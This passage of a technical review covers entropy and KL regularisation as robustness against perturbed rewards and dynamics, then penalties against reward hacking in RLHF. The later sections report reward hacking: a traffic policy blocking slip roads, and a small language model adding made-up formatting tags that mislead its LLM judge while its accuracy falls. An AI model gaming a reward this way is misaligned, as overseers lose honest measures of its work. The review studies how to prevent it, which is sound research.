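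Most of these changes also lie outside the set. Of the four equally likely outcomes, only the one that raises both rewards is feasible at β = 1. If one reward rises by 0.2 and the other falls by 0.2, the exponential average is 1.02, just over the limit.

Random reward errors tend to cancel over a long episode. The sum of 100 independent errors of ±0.2 is typically about 2 in magnitude, whereas an adversary who cuts the reward by 0.2 at each of 100 steps removes 20 in total.

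### A lower bound for altered dynamics

The reward guarantee does not extend to altered dynamics, which need a bound of their own. The 2021 theorem of Eysenbach and Levine covers episodes of T steps with positive rewards and transitions of finite entropy. The agent has to train on a pessimistic reward instead of r:

r̄(a,s) = (1/T) log r(a,s) + H(s'|a,s),

where H(s'|a,s) is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm gives low rewards more weight. The entropy term draws the agent towards places where the next state is already unpredictable, which should leave an adversary less to exploit.

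The proof turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward. Let p be the original transition probabilities and p̃ the altered ones.

1. Write the expected total reward under p̃ as an average under p, with each path weighted by the ratio of its two probabilities.
2. Take the logarithm and apply Jensen's inequality twice. The product of ratios becomes a sum, and each step contributes (1/T) log r − log(p/p̃).
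3. Treat log(p/p̃) as a reward perturbation and use the entropy duality to find its worst case.

The adversary has a budget ε for the whole episode:

E_π[ Σ_t log Σ_{a',s'} p(s'|a',s_t)/p̃(s'|a',s_t) ] ≤ ε.

For every altered environment within the budget, the theorem claims that the expected total reward plus the policy's entropy is at least

exp( J(r̄) + log T ),

where J(r̄) is the entropy-regularised objective for r̄ in the original environment, with β = 1.

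This bound is too high. Suppose that every step gives a reward of 1, an episode has ten steps, and the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. Each action leads deterministically to one next state. Then r̄ is zero, J(r̄) is 10 log 2 = 6.93, and the bound is 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240. But the agent's total reward is exactly 10 under any dynamics, or 16.9 with its entropy included.

The bound omits the adversary's budget ε, and subtracting ε inside the exponential corrects it. With ε = 6.93, the smallest budget that allows at least one environment here, the corrected bound is exactly 10. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* has a similar theorem that does subtract the budget. For a fixed ε, the correction doesn't change the best policy, so the advice to train on r̄ still holds.

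The correction does weaken Eysenbach and Levine's inference that a larger entropy bonus protects against more environments. They show that the budget ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, but at that minimum the subtraction cancels everything the policy's entropy adds to the bound.

The set of altered environments also excludes many ordinary changes. If a new obstacle blocks a move that was possible, the ratio p/p̃ is infinite and no budget is large enough to include the change. In Eysenbach and Levine's example with normally distributed next states, the adversary can shift the average next state only if it also makes the outcome noisier. A physics simulator usually computes a single next state for each action, so even a small change in a robot's mass gives the original transition zero probability, and the theorem therefore does not cover most of the changes that people test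 in simulation.

### Obstacles, displaced pucks and heavier robots

Eysenbach and Levine trained agents with soft actor-critic, then changed the environment. They do not report using the pessimistic reward r̄ in these experiments. Their navigation task gives a penalty of 10 for entering an obstacle, which can make the reward negative and its logarithm undefined.

| Task | Change at test time | Comparison | Result |
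|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | Different body mass | Two methods that train against an adversary | A strong entropy bonus does about as well or better |
| Pushing a puck to a goal | Obstacle across the direct route | Almost no bonus | The agent with the bonus often gets round it, and the other almost always collides |
| Pushing a puck to a goal | Puck displaced in a random direction after 20 steps | Several bonus strengths | Only the strongest bonus withstands large displacements |
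| Crossing a two-dimensional map | New L-shaped obstacle | No bonus, with and without added noise | The agent with the bonus often gets round it, and the noiseless agent always collides |
| Inserting a peg in a hole | Hole moved to the worst position that a search finds | No bonus | At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the agent with the bonus succeeds |

The peg task is the best test of an adversarial change because it used a separate search for each policy to find the most harmful hole position. Both agents succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly, and neither succeeded when it moved more than 2 cm. In between, their success rates differed because the agent without a bonus always took the same route to the hole, while the agent with the bonus used many.

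The displaced-puck experiment shows that protection depends on the strength of the bonus. All the agents did well when the puck was not moved, so testing only under ordinary conditions would not have revealed the difference between them. However, the displacement was random, so the experiment does not measure a worst case.

The navigation task comes closest to separating the effect of the bonus from the effect of randomness in general. Adding the same noise to every action of the unregularised agent let it get round the new obstacle, but also sent it into the low-reward regions it had learned to avoid. The agent with the bonus acted almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly later, when mistakes mattered less. This is evidence that the bonus adds randomness where it is useful, although it comes from one small task.

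The comparison with purpose-built methods is harder to interpret because they build on DDPG, an older learning algorithm than soft actor-critic. They also train a second player to interfere with the agent. Eysenbach and Levine gave these methods larger networks, a second value estimate and more exploration. The changes made little difference except on a hopping robot, where one adversarial method with larger networks became the best choice at high body mass. Comparing agents with very small and large entropy bonuses is cleaner, because both use the same algorithm.

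The strength of the bonus, 1/β, differed widely between experiments. It was 0.01 for the obstacle in the puck task and 10 for a task in which a robot arm presses a button. Reward scales vary between tasks, so a strength that protects an agent in one task may have almost no effect in another, or may severely harm the agent's performance.

All these results support the view that an agent with several ways to do a task copes better when one of them fails. They do not test the reward duality, because the rewards stayed the same, and the theorem does not cover the altered dynamics when the simulator is deterministic.

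### Altered rewards and altered observations

Eysenbach and Levine tested agents under altered rewards on four simulated control tasks. They compared an entropy-regularised agent with an ordinary policy-gradient method and an agent trained on adversarially chosen rewards. They scored each policy on its own worst-case reward, r − log π, and found that only the entropy-regularised agent did well.

This score is the sum of expected reward and entropy, which the regularised agent also maximised in training, though with a weight of 0.2 on entropy instead of 1. A good score confirms that the training worked, much as the grid-world check did, but it does not show how the agent performs under a reward function fixed in advance.

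The button task changed the agent's observations at test time. The experimenters shifted the button's observed position while leaving the world itself unchanged, so the agent received false information. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem with a KL penalty that compares the agent's policy before and after an adversary alters its observation. That penalty has no fixed reference policy, so evidence that it works does not support the reward guarantee.

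### Spreading visits across states

A policy can choose its actions at random and still follow roughly the same route every time. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* therefore studies a bonus for the entropy of μ(s), the share of time that the agent spends in each state. With |S| states and no extra budget for the adversary, the limit on reward perturbations is

(1/|S|) Σ_s exp(βΔr(s)) ≤ 1,

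where Δr(s) is the average perturbation in state s over the agent's own actions. This has the same form as the KL limit, with states in place of actions and a uniform reference distribution over states. The worst-case perturbation is

Δr(s) = (1/β) log( |S| μ(s) ).

The adversary lowers rewards in states the agent visits more than average and raises them elsewhere. The paper's table of worst-case rewards omits the factor |S|, and this omission shifts every reward by (log |S|)/β. A Shannon bonus and a KL penalty differ by the same kind of constant.

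Suppose there are 100 states and β = 1. An agent that divides its time equally between ten of them can lose log 10 = 2.30 in reward per step, while one that divides its time equally between fifty can lose only log 2 = 0.69. A penalty on the policy might be the same for both agents, because it depends only on how they choose actions in each state.

The set grows as the bonus gets stronger, because its limit includes the uniform reference. If the adversary has an extra budget ε, a very weak bonus protects against cuts of up to ε in every state. A very strong bonus protects against any perturbation that lowers the average reward over all states by at most ε, even if the adversary concentrates the cuts in a few states.

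### Walls, scattered obstacles and moved goals

The experiments in the same paper compare an agent with no bonus, one with a policy-entropy bonus, and one with both policy-entropy and state-entropy bonuses. The agents learned to cross an empty 8 × 8 grid from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right. For each agent with a bonus, the experimenters chose the strongest bonus that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5%. They trained 25 copies of each agent and tested every copy for 200 episodes.

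When a wall six squares long blocked part of the grid, the agent with the state-entropy bonus clearly did best. When seven small obstacles appeared at random, both kinds of bonus helped, and policy entropy alone did slightly better. These results fit the theory's distinction between large changes in one region and small changes everywhere. A robot arm that had to push a puck past a new obstacle also succeeded more often with the state-entropy bonus. Its success rate rose with the strength of the bonus and then levelled off.

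One follow-up experiment separates the effect of visiting a wide range of states from that of acting randomly. The experimenters trained an agent with both bonuses, then for two million more steps with only the state-entropy bonus. Its actions became much less random, but it remained about as robust. In this task, the variety of routes therefore mattered more than randomness at each step. Training with only the state-entropy bonus from the start was unstable, so the policy-entropy bonus was still useful.

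The walls do not test the paper's bound for altered dynamics. That bound limits the ratio of the time the agent spends in each state before the change to the time it spends there afterwards. The ratio is infinite if a wall makes a visited square unreachable.

Moving the goal comes closer to testing the duality, because it changes the reward but not the dynamics. The agent with the state-entropy bonus again did best, especially when the new goal was far from the old one. Moving a reward of 1 between two states in a 64-state world gives an exponential average of 1.017 at β = 1. This reward change is just outside the basic set, but an extra budget of ε = 0.017 would include it.

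The paper does not make this calculation or compare the agents' rewards with their guaranteed minimum. The simplest explanation is that agents that visit more squares are more likely to run into a moved goal. The experiment's result is consistent with the duality but does not test the duality's numerical prediction.

The benefit also depends on how many episodes the experimenters use to estimate the state entropy. With a single episode, an agent that always takes the same long route can score highest, because that route visits many squares. Such an agent has no alternative when something blocks its path. In the puck task, estimating state entropy from four episodes removed any clear advantage over policy entropy. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so the problem showed up only in altered environments.

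### Where entropy bonuses fall short

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* derives a more general result from the constant-reward example that exposed the mistake in the 2021 theorem. If every reward equals c, changing the dynamics cannot alter the average reward, so any penalty that exactly accounts for uncertain dynamics must be zero. A penalty that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics has the same value whatever the rewards are, so it would always have to be zero.

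No entropy bonus can exactly replace planning against uncertain dynamics. This agrees with Derman et al.'s formula, in which the penalty for uncertain transitions depends on the state values. An entropy bonus can still give a lower bound or happen to help in a particular task.

A second theorem concerns bad luck in an unchanged environment. For any strength of the bonus, there is a task in which the bonus lowers the average of the agent's worst outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount. The task offers two options with nearly equal expected rewards, one safe and the other with a small chance of a very large loss.

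Suppose the safe option always gives a reward of 1, and the gamble gives 2 with probability 0.99 and −99 with probability 0.01. The gamble's expected reward is 0.99, so an unregularised agent never takes it. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, the agent takes it 49.75% of the time. Its expected reward falls by only 0.005, but the average over the worst 1% of its outcomes falls from 1 to about −49.

The duality guarantees only an expected reward, so it does not rule out rare disasters. A designer who cares about them has to penalise them in the reward or use an objective that measures risk directly.

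### Rewards that rank policies alike

Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state. These terms cancel along a path except for the one from the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not change how policies rank. The worst-case reward that Husain and colleagues describe using state values is a shaping term with Φ = −V.

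*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the duality by keeping one representative from each family of rewards that differ only by shaping. If the shaping potential Φ is zero in the starting state, each policy's worst case over these representatives is the same as over the full set of rewards. For entropy and KL penalties, that worst case equals the regularised objective for the representative reward, up to the adversary's budget.

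The reduction therefore leaves the best policy unchanged and can only make it easier to find. In the practical algorithm, a neural network learns a shaping term to subtract from the reward, and PPO then trains the agent on the reduced reward.

A small grid world illustrates why this might help. An explicit adversary used gradient steps to search for harmful rewards, under a limit on the squared errors. A substantial part of its movement was in directions that do not change the ranking of policies, and removing those directions produced an agent with a higher worst-case return. This explanation does not apply to the entropy and KL versions, which replace the adversary with a formula.

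On eight larger tasks, including simulated robots and two Atari games, the method raised the average return by 17.6% with an entropy bonus and 39.0% with a KL penalty. With the KL penalty, it raised the return of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from 1,583 to 3,288. These are returns under the original reward, without perturbations. The exact theory gives both versions the same best policy, so the gains must come from better learning within the available training time.

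In a separate test on walking and running robots, the experimenters added random shifts to the reward during training, so an agent could earn reward by moving backwards. They then scored the agents on the original reward. This resembles a designer's mistake more closely than adding a new obstacle does, because the agent learns from a wrong reward and is judged by the right one.

The results for the Walker2d robot, with an entropy bonus, show how much a relative comparison can hide.

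| Training reward | With the shaping term removed | Ordinary entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,386 | 2,862 |
| With random shifts of radius 3 | −188 | −260 |

Removing the shaping term improved the return by about 72 points under the shifted rewards, but both agents had lost more than 3,000 points and failed at the task. Restoring the term in four equal steps lowered the return at each step, from −188 to −260, while subtracting a random shaping term gave −226, so the learned term seems to matter. But the main comparisons include no unregularised agent, so they cannot measure how much protection the entropy or KL penalty itself provides.

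## Choosing a penalty for language models trained on a learned reward

A language model is a policy whose state is a prompt and whose action is a reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to tune one. Developers first train the model on examples of good replies, which gives the reference policy π0. They then draw pairs of replies from it, ask people which reply in each pair is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a second neural network that gives every reply a score, the estimated reward r̂. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce replies with high scores, usually with a KL penalty for departing from π0. The score arrives only when the reply is complete, so one can treat the whole reply as a single action and use the results for single decisions.

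Reward models usually assume that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Only differences between rewards matter, so the comparisons cannot fix the general level of the rewards for a prompt. An equal overestimate of every reply, which a KL penalty does not cover, is therefore harmless here as long as one measures each policy by its gain over π0. Let e = r̂ − r_true be the error, shifted so that its average under π0 is zero. The bound for arbitrary true rewards becomes

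true gain over π0 ≥ apparent gain − (1/β) KL(π‖π0) − (1/β) log E_π0[exp(βe)].

The KL penalty hedges against overrated replies, provided that the exponential average of the error under the starting model is close to one.

### Replies that the starting model rarely gives

Replies that π0 rarely gives are the most likely reason for this condition to fail, because a few of them can dominate the average. The comparisons come from π0's replies, so the reward model has little or no data on the rare ones and has to extrapolate.

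Overrating a single long reply poses little danger, because the KL penalty for always producing that reply is large. If the reply has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and π0 gives each of them a probability of one half, the penalty is 13.9 at β = 10. But a flaw in a reward model usually affects a whole class of replies. Suppose the reward model overrates every reply that opens with a compliment, π0 writes such replies one time in 1,000, and all replies are actually equally good. The best KL-regularised policy at β = 10 then opens with a compliment 13% of the time if the overestimate is 0.5, and 96% of the time if it is 1.

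### Heavy-tailed errors

For some error distributions, the exponential average is infinite however strong the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, for which exp(tx) times the probability of an error above x grows without bound for every positive t. It proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution, any M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M and a KL divergence from the first below ε.

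The proof works by moving a little probability far into the tail. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under π0, for x ≥ 1. The table shows two policies that raise the probability of very large errors.

| Errors above | Probability under π0 | Probability under π | Rise in average error | KL(π‖π0) | D_2(π‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 50,000,000 |

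Both policies gain 15 points of score from errors alone, but the second has almost no KL divergence. If the errors were normally distributed with the same variance, the score could rise by at most 0.48 for the first policy and 0.02 for the second at these KL divergences. The last column shows the alpha-divergence at α = 2, which is larger for the policy with the smaller KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models. If the true value of replies has light tails, a policy with almost no divergence from π0 can be only slightly better than π0. Some policies therefore have a very high score and a tiny penalty but no real improvement. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value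 has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the best regularised policy without limit.

The first result shows that bad policies exist, not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together. The second assumes an independence that real reward models seem to violate, as they acknowledge. Light tails alone are also not enough for the guarantee at every β. For example, errors that exceed x with probability exp(−x) are light-tailed, but their exponential average is infinite for any β of 1 or more.

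Changing the penalty may not solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among replies that score above a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, as the threshold rises, the average true value of these replies falls back to that of π0 if the errors are heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if they are light-tailed. They mention a bounded reward model as one remedy. This rules out unlimited scores, but it does not prevent the large errors that occur when a disastrous reply gets an ordinary score.

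To find out which case applies, they measured the scores of two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with seven billion. Starling's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and less than 0.03 to the average score. A policy with the same divergence could instead give only replies that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of the model's ordinary replies.

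These measurements suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for those two models in 2024. They are weaker evidence about errors, because Kwa and colleagues measured the score and not how far it was from the true reward. A sample of 16,000 replies would also probably miss a class of replies that appears once in a million.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

The α = 2 penalty requires less of the errors. If v is the variance of the error under π0, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

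E_π[e] = E_π0[(π/π0 − 1)e] ≤ √(2D_2(π‖π0)) × √v.

This bound contains no exponential. If a reward model has a small mean squared error over the starting model's replies, it is accurate enough for every policy with a small chi-squared divergence from the starting model. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) build a training method on a version of this bound and argue that the KL penalty is too weak.

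The two penalties differ most in how far they let a reply's probability rise. If rewards lie in a range of width R, a KL-regularised policy can raise a reply's probability by a factor of up to about exp(βR). Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which reduces this limit to the order of 1 + βR. For R = 1 and β = 10, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. In the earlier example, the KL policy at β = 10 takes the overrated one-in-a-million action 99.8% of the time, while a policy with an α = 2 penalty of the same strength takes it 21 times in a million.

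Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four possible replies. A safe reply has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of one half under π0. Two rare replies, one with a reward of 1 and the other 0, have a probability of 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of labelled comparisons. The fourth reply has a reward of 0. The data may well contain neither rare reply, so the reward model can easily confuse them. Suppose n = 1,000 and the reward model swaps the rewards of the two rare replies. At β = 20, the KL policy gives the worthless rare reply 96% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.02, while the policy with the combined penalty gives it 0.5% of the time and earns 0.497. Strengthening the KL penalty by lowering β to 7 raises the KL policy's reward to 0.470. Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate example in which no strength of KL penalty works well.

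χPO modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats (1/β) log(π/π0) as the reward of each reply, up to a constant for each prompt. This expression is also the KL adversary's worst-case perturbation. χPO replaces log(π/π0) with π/π0 + log(π/π0) and limits extreme values.

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. With a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

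V exp(2R) √( C log(|Π|/δ) / n ), with C = 1 + 2D_2(π*‖π0),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the differences between the rewards that they imply. What matters is how well the data cover π*, whereas for DPO the corresponding bounds depend on the worst-covered candidate.

The assumptions are demanding, since the candidates must include the best regularised policy, and the best β depends on C and on the unknown true rewards. The factor exp(2R), which comes from the Bradley–Terry model, is 7.4 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have such a guarantee if people's preferences do not follow from any reward function.

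They tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

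The difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise at the usual setting, shown in the first row. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates too weak a penalty or too much training. This helps a developer who cannot measure the true reward, but the results do not show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO by much.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a chi-squared penalty from a different assumption about the reward. They call r̂ a proxy for the true reward if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that a starting policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In their traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times under normal driving. But a policy that maximises average speed makes some cars block the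 motorway slip roads so that traffic on the motorway moves freely.

Let g be the trained policy's gain in proxy reward over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the proxy, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which is 2D_2. Write corr for the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/corr) [ g − √(1 − corr²) √χ² ],

where the true gain is in standard deviations of the true reward. This leads to a penalty of λ√χ², with λ equal to √(1 − corr²) times the standard deviation of the proxy. In terms of the adversary, λ√χ² is the most that a perturbation can take from the policy if its average under the starting policy is zero and its standard deviation there is at most λ.

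A follow-up paper derives the exact worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let an adversary choose any true reward with the given correlation, and find that

true gain ≥ corr × g − √(1 − corr²) √(χ² − g²).

For corr = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the first bound is 0.189 and the second is 0.200. The second bound is never lower, but for a positive g the two are positive in exactly the same cases, when

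g > √(1 − corr²) √χ².

The largest possible g for a given divergence is √χ², so the policy must achieve at least √(1 − corr²) of the largest possible gain. The required share is 60% at a correlation of 0.8 and 92% at 0.4. If scores are normally distributed, a policy that picks only from the best-scoring 1% of replies achieves 27%, which is enough only if the correlation is above 0.96. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement only for good proxies or cautious policies.

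For a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, a penalty on the occupancy measure is the same as a penalty on the policy. The two differ when the agent's actions affect what it sees next. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, under their correlation assumption, almost no penalty on the policy alone can guarantee a minimum gain, because small changes in behaviour can lead to states that the starting policy rarely visits. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

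| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions |

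For the language model, whose true reward was the score of a larger reward model, almost all the benefit comes from using any penalty. The 0.13 advantage of chi-squared over KL is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The results for insulin dosing are much clearer and support penalising states as well as actions. These results are more relevant to language models that act as agents over many steps than to chatbots.

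The occupancy penalty takes more computation because it can't be calculated from the policy's probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train an extra network, a discriminator, to estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures. Liu and colleagues found that the original schedule trained this network too little, and that training it longer reduced the time the policy spent in states and actions the starting policy never visits. They also prove that the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the error can take 16 times as much data.

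Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's. This comparison partly repeats the training objective, because it scores policies on the worst case at the correlation used in training. It also leaves out trajectories that reach states and actions the starting policy never visits, where the adversary could make the reward arbitrarily low. In a fairer test, which sampled 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks, the new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The main practical difficulty is still choosing the correlation. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do this, and picked 0.4 for the language model after trying several values.

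### Capping the probability of each reply

An older proposal, the quantilizer, limits the policy more directly. Jessica Taylor, then at the AI safety research institute MIRI, proposed it as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a utility function. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

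A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by estimated reward, keeps the best-scoring share q of what π0 would do, and draws from that share at random. For example, with q = 0.01 it picks from the top 1%. No action's probability can then exceed 1/q times its probability under π0. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

E_π[cost] ≤ (1/q) E_π0[cost].

If one in a million plans drawn from π0 causes a crash, at most one in 10,000 plans drawn from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will cause one. The designer does not have to know what the harm is, only that π0 rarely causes it.

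Under the cap, reward errors can reduce a policy's expected reward by at most the average error over the most overrated fraction q of π0's actions. This is at most the average overestimate under π0 (counting underestimates as zero), divided by q. With q = 0.01, an action that π0 takes one time in a million can have a probability of at most 0.0001 under the quantilizer, however much the reward model overrates it. Neither a KL nor a chi-squared penalty limits an action's probability independently of its score.

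A developer can get a similar cap without any training by drawing 100 replies from π0 and returning the one with the highest score. Each reply is then at most 100 times as likely as it is under π0. The cap must apply to whole replies, because a separate cap of 100 on each of 200 tokens would allow a combined factor of 100²⁰⁰. However, the policy can never do better than the best replies π0 can already produce. If good replies are one in a million under π0, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives them at most one time in 10,000.

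### Penalising the gradient

All the penalties so far keep the policy near π0, which also limits what it can learn. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering training towards regions where the reward model is accurate, even if they are far from π0. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient, which measures how fast the expected score changes with the network's parameters. This favours flat maxima of the score over sharp ones.

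The argument assumes that the true reward changes smoothly between similar replies, so if two similar replies have very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues prove that if a policy often produces such pairs, the reward model must be inaccurate, and that flat maxima make such pairs less likely. However, a reward model can be inaccurate even when such pairs are rare, because it can be smoothly and consistently wrong. The proof also requires continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose from a list of tokens.

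Training on Reddit summaries gave some direct evidence for the link, as the gradient norm, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's error rose and fell together. The table compares the final models. For general instructions, it shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred to a reference reply. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it shows the percentage of correct answers.

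| Task and source of reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
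| Mathematics, fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty does best in every row. For the instruction task, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method, so the KL penalty there was not badly tuned. The gains are largest where the reward is easiest to exploit. When they repeated the process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the advantage was greatest with the least accurate reward models. The gradient penalty adds little computation. In one mathematics experiment, it increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

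The gradient penalty has no guarantee against reward errors like the one for KL. It depends on the reward model and the network's parameters as well as on the policy, so convex duality does not give a fixed set of reward errors that the penalty protects against. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the reward model has a flat region of wrong scores, the penalty may even lead the policy there. The evidence for the penalty so far comes from experiments on small models.

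### Resetting or dropping the KL term

Some developers keep the KL penalty but periodically reset the reference policy to the current one, which lets the policy move further from the original reference π0. If training reaches the optimum in each round, the policy after i rounds is proportional to π0 exp(iβr̂), which is the optimum for a penalty i times weaker. The guarantee relative to π0 therefore weakens with every reset.

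In practice, resets can still help. On the summary task, they raised the share of summaries that beat a reference from 62.2% to 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a half-billion-parameter model. The share hardly changed for a 1.5-billion-parameter model (82.5% and 82.0%). Ackermann and colleagues found that no fixed strength of the KL penalty matched the resets for the one-billion-parameter model. They attribute the benefit to the course of training, which settles in flatter regions before each reset. The duality describes only the optimum, so it cannot explain this benefit.

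Other developers drop the penalty when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and OLMo models did so in 2025, while the team behind Kimi kept the penalty to stabilise training. If the checker is right, the penalty has little reward error to protect against and mostly limits learning. The results for mathematics with a fixed rule fit this explanation, since the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and barely changed the larger model's.

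Dropping the penalty is dangerous when a language model judges the answers to the same problems. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to add brackets and made-up formatting tags that misled the judge, so its score rose while its accuracy fell. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty. A reward can therefore be unreliable even when the task is checkable.

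Even a fixed rule can reward the wrong thing. The rule for GSM8K gave credit for correct formatting as well as the right answer, and without a penalty the model concentrated on the formatting. After the first 250 steps on MATH, a harder set of problems, the unpenalised model kept improving on the easiest questions but got worse on the hardest.

### What each penalty requires of the errors

The KL, chi-squared and quantilizer bounds can all apply to the same policy, which makes their requirements easy to compare. For example, a policy that picks from the best-scoring 1% of π0's replies has a KL divergence from π0 of log 100, or 4.6, and a D_2 of 49.5, and it multiplies no probability by more than 100. The table gives the upper limit that each bound places on this policy's average error. The normal errors have mean zero and variance 0.75, like the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier example.

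| Measure of departure from π0 | What must be small under π0 | Bound for normal errors | Bound for heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Exponential average of the error | 2.63 | none |
| Chi-squared divergence | Variance of the error | 8.62 | 8.62 |
| Largest probability ratio | Average overestimate | 34.5 | 22.2 |
| Exact worst case | | 2.31 | 5.46 |

For light-tailed errors, the KL bound is close to the exact worst case and the others are very loose. For heavy-tailed errors, the KL penalty gives no bound, and the chi-squared bound is the tightest of those that remain. If the errors also had infinite variance, only the cap on the probability ratio would still give a bound.

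The weaker requirements are also easier to check. A developer can estimate the average overestimate from a sample of π0's replies that people have rated carefully, and the variance from a somewhat larger sample, as long as the errors are not too extreme. A developer cannot establish the exponential average by sampling alone, so one who relies on a KL penalty needs some other reason to believe large overestimates are rare.
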